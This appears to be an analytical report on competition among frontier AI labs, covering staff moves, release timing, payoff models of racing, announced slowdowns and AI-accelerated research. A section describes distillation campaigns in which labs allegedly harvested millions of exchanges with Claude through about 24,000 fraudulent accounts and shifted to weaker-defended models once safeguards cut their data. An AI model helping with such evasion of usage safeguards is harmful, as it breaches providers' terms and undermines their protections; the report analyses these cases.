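Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical workers, has counted such moves more widely, using public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. About 60% of those who left in the latest twelve months joined one of three direct competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

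Zeki also reports a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images and sound as well as text), because 19.2% of leavers specialised in them compared with 15.6% of joiners. This looks like a mistake, or at least a confusing use of "net loss". If 200 people joined and 100 left, DeepMind would have gained about 31 of these specialists and lost about 19, a net gain even if their share of the staff fell.

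Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's position worsened around the time it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggest that the rules made DeepMind less attractive. The timing doesn't establish this. Current and former employees gave other explanations, including rivals' cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. The largest group of leavers went to Anthropic, which itself withholds research on capabilities. Some researchers probably left over publishing, but the data can't separate them from people who left for money.

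These figures also don't measure how much knowledge people pass on when they move. A language-model specialist who moves may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, or may know things the new employer had already worked out.

### Training on a rival's answers

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also train a student on answers collected from a competitor's product, usually in breach of its terms of service. The student learns from the teacher's answers and sometimes from its explanations of its reasoning, but the rival doesn't get the teacher's weights or training code.

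Distillation depends on release more directly than the other routes do, because a rival can't query a model that nobody outside the lab can use. It can also start soon after release. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

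In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it yet, according to a letter seen by Reuters and cited by Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not replied to their newspaper, the state-run Global Times, when it published the article. By September, Anthropic said it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese labs since its February disclosure, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

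OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI linked the core of a campaign dating back to July to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

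The American government supports the labs' complaints. On 8 September, three security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024. None of the four immediately responded to requests for comment, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Its commerce ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This defence of the technique doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

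Anthropic gives a detailed account and says that other companies saw some of the same activity, so large-scale collection seems likely. Outsiders can't verify who was responsible, because the companies reporting the activity haven't published the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with the labs it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips. It argues that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

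The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a student model improved. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million to DeepSeek. Even that many could matter, since R1's reinforcement learning used roughly 146,000 prompts, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many of the exchanges it used or what they added.

Some indirect evidence suggests that distillation saves time. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned his researchers in 2023 from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. His decision shows that he expected a slowdown, but it doesn't measure how much time ByteDance lost.

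Chinese labs that distil American models could still surpass them on some tasks, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has argued that they "can never get ahead of us" because they rely on distillation. A model trained only to imitate another will struggle to surpass it. But a lab can also use the other model to write practice problems or grade answers, both of which Anthropic says it observed, and then improve its own model through reinforcement learning.

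A leader can make distillation harder without withdrawing its model. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%, according to International Business Times UK. Anonymous sources said the labs accused of distillation then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences were weaker. Neither OpenAI nor the accused labs had confirmed this. If it is true, one lab's defences may do little to protect the leaders as a group.

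### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Closed challengers such as Google and Anthropic have sometimes retaken first place within weeks.

A lag in months depends on both the capability gap between the models and how fast the frontier is moving. If the best score on an index rises by one point a month, a model four points behind is four months behind. If the best score rises by two points a month, the same four-point gap is a two-month lag.

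Benchmark scores can also make the follower look closer to the leader than it is in everyday use. Developers know the popular tests and can train models for the skills those tests measure. R1 matched o1 on mathematics, but Guo and colleagues list weaknesses that mathematics tests don't measure. R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and it did worse when users included worked examples in their questions. It was also not much better than DeepSeek's previous model at software engineering, because checking each attempt took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

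Customers' spending suggests that such differences matter. On Vercel, most of the money went to Anthropic, even though open models processed most of the text. Habit may explain part of that, but many customers evidently didn't consider a model a few months behind on benchmarks an adequate substitute.

The published lags also compare models that the public can use, so they leave out any time a leader spent using a model privately. Cottier estimates that DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher by nine months. For much of that time, an outsider would have thought DeepMind was further behind OpenAI than it was.

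### Copying or parallel research

A four-month lag could mean that rivals need four months to copy a released model, or that they are doing their own research and happen to be four months behind. Suppose the leader has a model ready in January and can sell it at once or wait until March.

| Type of rival | Leader releases in January | Leader releases in March |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the released model | Catches up in May, four months later | Catches up in July, four months later |
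| Does its own research | Catches up in May, four months later | Catches up in May, two months later |

If the leader releases in January, a rival that copies the release looks identical to one that reaches the same capability through its own research. Waiting until March would delay the copier by two months, but the independent researcher would progress at the same pace, so the leader would only lose two months of sales without competition. To tell the two kinds of rival apart, we would need to see whether rivals' progress shifts when a leader changes its release date, and labs don't run that experiment.

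The cases so far point to both parallel research and copying. DeepSeek had its training method before OpenAI announced o1, which suggests parallel research, while MiniMax's alleged switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests copying. Anthropic's new safeguards could provide a partial test. If copying Claude was an important reason these labs stayed close, they should fall further behind on the skills they were copying, unless they have found another model to copy.

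## Why labs release sooner than they would if they could agree to wait

A lab with a finished model could usually spend longer testing it before releasing it. But if the leading lab waits alone, it loses part of its lead to any rival doing its own research, even if all the labs would do better by waiting together.

### What a month of delay costs

Suppose a leading lab finishes a model in January and expects four months alone on the market. Each month is worth $0.5 billion, the upper estimate of GPT-5's monthly gross profit. One possible rival will finish its own model in May whatever the leader does. Another can only copy the leader's model, which takes four months after release.

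| Leader releases in | Rival arrives in May regardless | Rival copies the model four months after release |
|---|---|---|
| January | four months alone, $2 billion | four months alone, $2 billion |
| February | three months alone, $1.5 billion | four months alone, $2 billion |
| March | two months alone, $1 billion | four months alone, $2 billion |

Each month of delay costs the leader $500 million if it faces the independent rival, but only about $17 million if it faces the copier. With the copier, the leader still earns the same $2 billion a month later, so it loses only a month's interest, at 10% a year.

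A leader rarely knows which kind of rival it has. If it thinks the two kinds are equally likely, a month of delay costs it about $260 million on average. It also has several rivals, and any one of them can end the lead by finishing its own model, so planning for the fixed date is safer.

The leader has to weigh that cost against the benefit of more testing. Suppose another month of tests would cut the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%, and an accident would cost the lab $10 billion. The extra month would then save the lab $200 million on average. That is enough to justify waiting if rivals can only copy, but not if one of them will arrive in May. If an accident would also cost other people $40 billion, the extra month would prevent $1 billion of harm on average, but the lab has no financial reason to count the $800 million that would fall on others.

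The May date is fixed only if the rival refuses to wait. If both labs spent an extra month on testing, the rival would arrive in June and the leader would still have its four-month lead.

### Why two labs may both rush

Suppose two evenly matched labs, A and B, have each finished a model. Each can release its model early or wait and test it first. They earn 5 each if both wait, and 3 each if both release early, because accidents are then more likely. A lab that waits while the other releases early earns 2. The result depends on what a lab earns if it releases early while the other waits.

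Author's own example, in which a lone early release pays 7 (A's payoff comes first):

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| A releases early | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If lab B waits, lab A earns 7 by releasing early and 5 by waiting. If B releases early, A earns 3 by doing the same and 2 by waiting. A earns more by releasing early either way, and so does B, so both release early and earn 3 each when they could have earned 5 each by waiting. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to wait doesn't solve it, because a lab that breaks its promise gains 2 if the other lab waits. A fine of more than 2 for releasing early would solve it.

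Author's own example, in which a lone early release pays 4.5:

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5, 5 | 2, 4.5 |
| A releases early | 4.5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Here A does better by matching B, whether B waits or releases early. It is stable for both labs to wait or for both to release early, because neither gains by switching alone. On these numbers, A should wait only if it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that B will wait too. If one lab promises to wait and the other believes it, that could be enough for both to wait.

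### How large a first-mover advantage it takes

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) use a model to work out what puts two firms in one situation or the other. Two identical firms each have an AI system that they can start selling in either of two periods. With probability λ, the system is unsafe and causes a catastrophe as soon as it goes on sale. A firm selling alone earns 1 per period if its system is safe and pays *L* in liability if it is unsafe. If both firms are selling, each takes half the profit or liability.

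A firm that releases in the first period finds out whether its system is safe, and withdraws it if it isn't. A firm that waits can test its system privately. The tests catch an unsafe system with probability β and never flag a safe one. The waiting firm also learns about its own system from what happened to its rival's, because the risks are correlated. Choi and colleagues assume this correlation because AI developers build their systems in similar ways, so the systems may share flaws.

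If one firm releases a safe system early and the other follows later, the first has a first-mover advantage and keeps a share *k* of the market, where *k* is more than half.

Releasing an untested system earns a firm (1 − λ) − λ*L* on average in the first period. Choi and colleagues mostly study cases where this is negative, because otherwise both firms release at once and that is also the most profitable choice for the pair. Call the expected loss *E*. If tests are perfect and the two periods count equally, the gain from being first is

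*F* = *s* × (*k* − ½)

where *s* is the chance that both systems are safe. Comparing *F* with *E* gives the entry conditions:

| Gain from being first | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| more than *E* | both release early, whatever they expect of each other |
| between half of *E* and *E* | both release early or both wait, depending on what they expect |
| less than half of *E* | both wait |

The halfway point comes from the assumption that two firms split the expected loss if both release early. A firm that releases early alone bears all of it, so a firm expects to lose less by releasing early if its rival does too.

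A fairly small advantage in market share is enough to cause a race. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the systems are unsafe, and a catastrophe would cost a firm ten times its profit for a period. An early release then loses 0.1 on average. If the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, *s* is 0.9. A first mover that keeps 65% of the market gains 0.135, so both firms rush and earn 0.40 each, instead of the 0.45 they would have earned if both had waited. At 60% the gain is 0.09, and both rushing and both waiting are stable outcomes. At 55% the gain is 0.045, so both firms wait.

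Because the tests are perfect in this version, the firms learn nothing from an early release that they couldn't have learned safely. Releasing early only adds the risk of a catastrophe and moves customers from one firm to the other.

Correlated risks make a race more likely. The first mover gains market share only if both systems are safe, which happens more often when their risks are correlated. In the example, a 62% share gives a gain of 0.108 with perfect correlation and 0.097 with none. That drop is just enough to make the race depend on expectations instead of being certain.

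### When each firm waits for the other to test the market

Real tests miss things, so an early release can teach both firms something. Each would then like the other to go first.

Suppose the two systems are certain to be both safe or both unsafe, with a 63% chance that they are unsafe. A catastrophe costs as much as one period's profit, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems, and a first mover keeps 75% of the market. Counting a full period's profit as 100, the model gives these payoffs:

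| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Firm releases early | 1.8 | 5.5 |

Each firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival releases first, the firm learns whether its own system is safe without having to release it. So both firms wait and earn 4.7 each, although they would earn 5.5 each if they released together. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

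The paper's general case has three regimes: a race to the bottom, insufficient entry, and one where competition makes no difference. The risk determines which of these are possible. The ranges below follow from the paper's formulas, assuming that the first mover keeps 75% of the market and a catastrophe costs one period's profit.

| Chance that a system is unsafe | Effect of competition |
|---|---|
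| 50% to 60% | firms may release early when waiting would earn them more |
| 60% to 73% | firms may wait when releasing early would earn them more |
| above 73% | none, because both firms wait whether or not they cooperate |

Below 50%, both firms release early, which is also the most profitable choice. In the first two ranges, the distortion appears only for some combinations of test quality and correlation. The ranges also assume that when two outcomes are stable, the firms settle on the one that is more profitable for both. If fear of missing out could make them rush instead, races can also happen at higher levels of risk.

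Google's wait before ChatGPT looks a little like insufficient entry, because OpenAI's release showed that the public would put up with a chatbot's mistakes. But nothing suggests that Google was waiting for a rival to find this out.

Choi and colleagues judge whether entry is insufficient by the firms' combined profit, so insufficient entry may not be a problem for society. If a catastrophe would do enough harm to everyone else, and the future doesn't count for much more than the present, society does best when both firms wait.

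Choi and colleagues also show that firms may still race even when liability is set well. If liability is *D* / (1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm from a catastrophe and *C* is the benefit to consumers for every 1 of profit, the choice that is best for the two firms together is also best for society. For example, if consumers gain 2 for every 1 of profit, the firm should pay a third of the harm. But each firm still wants to take market share from the other, so they may still race. They suggest regulating risky releases directly or reducing the first-mover advantage, for instance through public support for open-weight models.

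### How well the model fits AI labs

The result depends heavily on *k*, the share of the market that a first mover keeps, and nobody has measured *k* for leading labs. The evidence on whether customers stay after a rival catches up is mixed. If customers leave quickly, *k* is close to a half and the model predicts that labs will wait.

In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) examined whether earlier releases got more likes among 66,935 models that developers had adapted from popular open models on Hugging Face. Their estimate implies about 3% fewer likes for each month of delay, after allowing for downloads. This is weak evidence about leading labs, because likes aren't revenue and because the researchers counted likes on a single date, so earlier models had longer to collect them.

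Another assumption of the model is that both firms are ready at the same time. A lab that is ready four months before its nearest rival can spend one month on testing and still release first, though it gives up a quarter of its lead. The pressure to skip tests should be strongest when two labs expect to finish within days or weeks of each other.

Finally, the firms in the model can stop further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system. A lab can do this with a system that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A flaw may also take much longer to notice than the model assumes.

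### OpenAI's testing time and its "code red"

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to assess the risks of new models. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report cited eight people familiar with the matter, and OpenAI had also cut the resources for this work. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called the change reckless. Both articles and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) rely on the Financial Times, so they don't confirm the story independently.

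The timing fits the theory. GPT-4 had no close rival and led Epoch AI's index for nearly a year, whereas by April 2025 several labs were taking turns in first place. But the number of days spent testing is a rough measure of how careful a lab is. A small upgrade to a familiar model needs less checking than GPT-4 did, and labs may have become faster at running the same tests. The reported cut in resources is more worrying, because faster testing doesn't explain it.

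OpenAI's "code red" is a clearer case of a lab reacting to a rival. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Goldman (2025) reported on 2 December that Sam Altman had declared the code red in an internal memo. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025), ChatGPT's traffic was slowing and OpenAI feared losing customers to Google. OpenAI put projects such as advertising on hold to improve ChatGPT, and released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

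OpenAI denied that the code red had determined GPT-5.2's release date. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the model had been in development for many months. As Kahn (2025) notes in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, some customers had been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the memo.

The Verge's sources gave a different account, which Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* quotes. They said OpenAI had planned to launch later in December but moved the date up because of competition. Some employees reportedly wanted to delay the release to improve the model.

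Both accounts can be true. OpenAI couldn't have built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but it could have chosen to release a finished model sooner. If the original date was in December, OpenAI moved the release up by less than three weeks. Competition seems to have affected the last stage of the work, when a lab normally does its final checks. There is no public evidence that OpenAI skipped any.

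Gemini 3 did less damage to ChatGPT than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025), but OpenAI had to decide before it knew this. Fear of what a rival might do can be enough to make a lab release sooner, as in the second payoff table.

### New flagships and cheaper versions

If competition were pushing labs to release sooner and sooner, the gaps between releases should shrink. Sullivan (2026), in the business magazine Fast Company, compared the first half of 2026 with July to late September.

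| Company | Average gap, first half | Average gap, second half so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 days | 26 days |
| OpenAI | 46 days | 51 days |

Anthropic sped up and OpenAI slowed slightly, although Sullivan's article describes both as speeding up. At the average rates for the second half, Anthropic would have released only about three models since July and OpenAI about two, so one more or one fewer would change those averages a lot.

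Many of these releases weren't new flagships either. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are faster, cheaper models based on its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said matched its flagship, Claude Fable 5.1, on most tasks and cost about 40% less to run than the previous Opus. Sullivan found that the time between entirely new flagship models had changed little during the year at either company.

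A cheaper version mostly competes on price. It usually adds less risk than a new flagship because customers already have access to something at least as capable, although the lower price lets more people use it. Choi and colleagues model a race to release systems whose risks nobody knows yet, so the time between new flagships is the better test. Sullivan's figures don't show that interval shrinking in 2026, but it could still be shorter than the labs would choose if they could coordinate.

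### Releases before a share listing

Labs also release models to impress investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Sullivan wrote. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told him that labs time releases to protect market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a financial data company, said that before going public, each company has to show that its research spending repeatedly produces improvements.

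The money at stake can be much more than a month's lead is worth. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If a well-timed release had raised the share price by 1%, the company would have collected about $800 million more. This gives a lab a reason to hurry even if no rival is about to catch up.

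Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the listing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out the timing. The timing could easily be a coincidence, because a company that releases a model every 26 days has about a 38% chance of releasing one in any ten-day period.

Rolfes also asked whether faster releases bring lasting revenue or only shorten each model's life. If every lab speeds up to impress investors, none stands out, and each has less time to earn back its research costs.

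### Promises to wait

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the revised policy no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the payoff tables, since a lab with a long lead can pause and stay in front. But leads are usually short, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue development when they are, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

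In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by 1,171 staff at leading AI companies, described the same "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down unilaterally. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

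For a few weeks that summer, labs seemed to slow down without an agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull in August to a motor race under a caution flag, when no driver may overtake. Under the second payoff table, labs would hold back like this if each expected the others to wait. But the White House was planning to vet new models, which could have made labs hesitate for separate reasons. The lull was over by 22 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had all released models within two days.

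On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards, and international coordination on the rate of progress. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also endorsed the essay, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest labs had all publicly supported a slower pace.

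IBTimes Australia contrasts this with a busy week of launches in early October, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. But Haiku is a small, cheap model, and a lab can sell it while still slowing down its most capable ones. The more serious weakness was that the labs hadn't agreed how much to slow down or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

A firm agreement might also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and critics called even the informal understanding a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to the fuller Chinese version of UA.News' article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The labs may therefore need the government's permission to agree to wait.

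On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to "self-police". A public promise could help if the labs are in the position shown in the second table, because each needs only to be fairly confident that the others will wait. But if a lab gains as much from releasing early alone as it does in the first table, a promise with no penalty for breaking it changes nothing.

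### What had changed by December 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

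This looks like a lab waiting alone, which is the worse choice in the first payoff table. If the next model comes out six weeks late and a rival keeps to its own schedule, the lab would lose about $700 million at $0.5 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in late 2026 was much higher than OpenAI's had been when it sold GPT-5, so its loss could be larger. But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the pause, which will make up some of the time. A company may also accept a loss because it cares about safety, or because it would lose more than six weeks of lead if someone stole its weights.

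Outsiders can't check how long the pause is because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or will see when pretraining begins. But the company had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. Anthropic probably did postpone something, but it is less clear how much.

Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models. Zvi's *AI #196* mentions OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon, all from November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The labs must have trained these models before Amodei's announcement, so the releases don't show that rivals ignored the slowdown. Anthropic had also released new models that month.

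Amodei also asked Congress for rules binding every leading lab. One would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. As he described it, that rule would slow research but let the lab sell the model in the meantime. His proposal to let the government block releases would do more to stop a lab from rushing, because a lab that expected to be blocked would gain little by skipping tests.

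OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and requiring labs to prove their safeguards before going further. They didn't say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would write rules they can afford to follow and start-ups can't. Amodei said the rules should apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but he left a regulator to set the threshold.

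The labs may have a commercial reason to want a slowdown even if the rules treat everyone equally. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slower development would suit them because each new model costs so much more than the last. The labs also earn more in both payoff tables when they all wait. Their appeals for regulation could therefore reflect fear of an accident, a wish to spend less on competing, or both.

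Congress had not acted by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Anthropic said it would extend its pause if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. UA.News cites a Yahoo Finance assessment that a longer pause might not affect the company's results until the second half of 2027.

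## When a lab gains by keeping a model to itself

The calculations so far assume that a model earns nothing until the lab sells it. But a lab can use a model in its own research before releasing it, and that may be worth more than early sales. A lab may also delay a release because it is short of chips, or because it expects the release to help its rivals or cause harm that it would have to pay for. AI companies call the use of a model in their own work *internal deployment*, whether or not the public can use the model too.

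### Chips for customers or chips for research

A lab can sell a model and use it in-house at the same time, because copying the weights costs almost nothing. What it may lack is enough chips to do both. It gains by moving some chips from customers to research if

*m* × *g* > *r*

where *r* is the revenue the chips would have earned from customers, *m* is the number of months by which they bring the next model forward, and *g* is the gross profit from each extra month of lead. The cost of the chips doesn't appear because the lab pays it either way.

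OpenAI's reported margin of 33% in 2025 means that each dollar spent on inference brought in about $1.50. At that rate, chips that cost $100 million to run for a month would earn about $150 million from customers. If a month of lead is worth $500 million, a lab should use the chips for research instead when that brings the next model forward by more than nine days.

The average combines paying and free users, who bring in very different amounts. OpenAI earned about $2.90 for each dollar it spent on serving paying users, so taking chips away from them would be worthwhile only if it saved more than about 17 days. Free users bring in almost nothing at first, so a lab short of chips would probably cut their use first and lose some future subscribers.

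A shortage of chips is a good reason for a lab to sell less of a model, but rarely a reason to withhold it entirely. The first chips a lab moves into research probably help most, and each further batch helps less. Most labs will therefore split their chips between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, when it spent nearly as much on computing for research as on inference. A lab can also raise its prices to reduce demand and earn more from each chip that still serves customers.

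The shortage seems to be real. A commenter on *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* estimated that Anthropic's revenue, then about $44 billion a year, could pay for three or four gigawatts of computing (the industry measures data centres by the power they draw). The commenter thought Anthropic had only 1 to 1.5 gigawatts of its own for customers and research combined. These are an outsider's rough guesses, but a company in that position can't simply buy enough computing to avoid choosing between the two.

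The essay argues that labs will eventually earn more by running their own businesses with their best models. Its main example is financial trading, where an advantage loses value as more firms get it. A model that predicts prices slightly better than any other might be worth a great deal to a firm that has it alone, but very little if fifty firms have it. Most industries aren't like that. Another commenter asks why shopping centres rent out their units instead of running the shops. A lab that wanted to develop drugs would need people who know how to run clinical trials, whereas it already employs AI researchers.

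### How a better model speeds up the next one

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a lab with better internal models than its competitors makes faster progress on its next model, which in turn speeds up work on the one after. The leader can keep pulling further ahead as long as progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

Suppose a lab needs twelve months to develop its next model, and each new model makes its researchers 1.5 times as fast. If each jump is also 1.2 times as hard as the last, the following two models take 9.6 and 7.7 months. If each is 1.8 times as hard, they take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and the lab slows down despite having better tools.

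The leader has a reason to withhold a model because rivals can buy access and use it to speed up their own research. The loop alone doesn't give the leader that reason, since the lab can use the model for research and sell it too. Rivals would be using the model as a programmer or research assistant, which is separate from distillation, where they would train on its answers.

Suppose the leader keeps a new model to itself for six months and works 1.5 times as fast as a rival that lacks it. The leader does nine months' worth of research while the rival does six, so its lead grows by three months. If the leader had sold the model from the start, and the rival had used it equally well, neither would have gained on the other. If a month of lead and a month of sales are each worth $500 million, the leader gains $1.5 billion in lead but gives up $3 billion in sales.

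More generally, keeping the model pays if

(*f* − 1) × *g*₂ > *g*₁

where *f* is the leader's research speed relative to a rival without the model, *g*₁ is the monthly gross profit from selling this model, and *g*₂ is the value of a month's lead with the next one. If the two models are worth the same per month, the leader has to work more than twice as fast as its rival. If the next model is worth three times as much, 1.34 times as fast is enough. Withholding is therefore more attractive in a fast-growing market. It is less attractive if rivals would have made poor use of the model anyway, or already have one nearly as good.

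The loop hadn't created a lasting leader by the time Korinek and Vipra published their paper. In their first draft, from September 2023, they described GPT-4 as having a significant technological lead. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. AI was already writing some of the code at large technology companies by then, including more than a quarter of new code at Google, but it was much less capable than the models of 2026.

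Korinek and Vipra suggest weakening the loop by making labs share research results and ensuring that outsiders quickly get access to the leading companies' best tools, though they add that openness may carry safety risks. Amodei's proposal that labs wait before using a new model in their research would also slow the loop.

### How much of its research Anthropic has handed to Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI isn't involved. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as "leads", it completes most of a task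 from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works alone.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, which would make the rise steeper.

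Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, to identify the work. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July, and that an agent based on Claude classified 15,000 tasks, which means Claude was rating its own contribution. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A consistent bias would distort the 26% figure, but the direction of change might still be right.

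The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Anthropic has run into this limit. As Claude wrote more code, the company found that human code review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

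Staff surveys haven't settled the question of speed either. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised the survey evidence. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and METR's own research showed that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed response options. It also warned that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it.

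Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. But Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a November estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR made the estimate after examining internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so the two findings don't flatly contradict each other. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

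The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. With the internal models included, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Rivals and governments that judge a leading lab by its released models may therefore underestimate how fast it is progressing.

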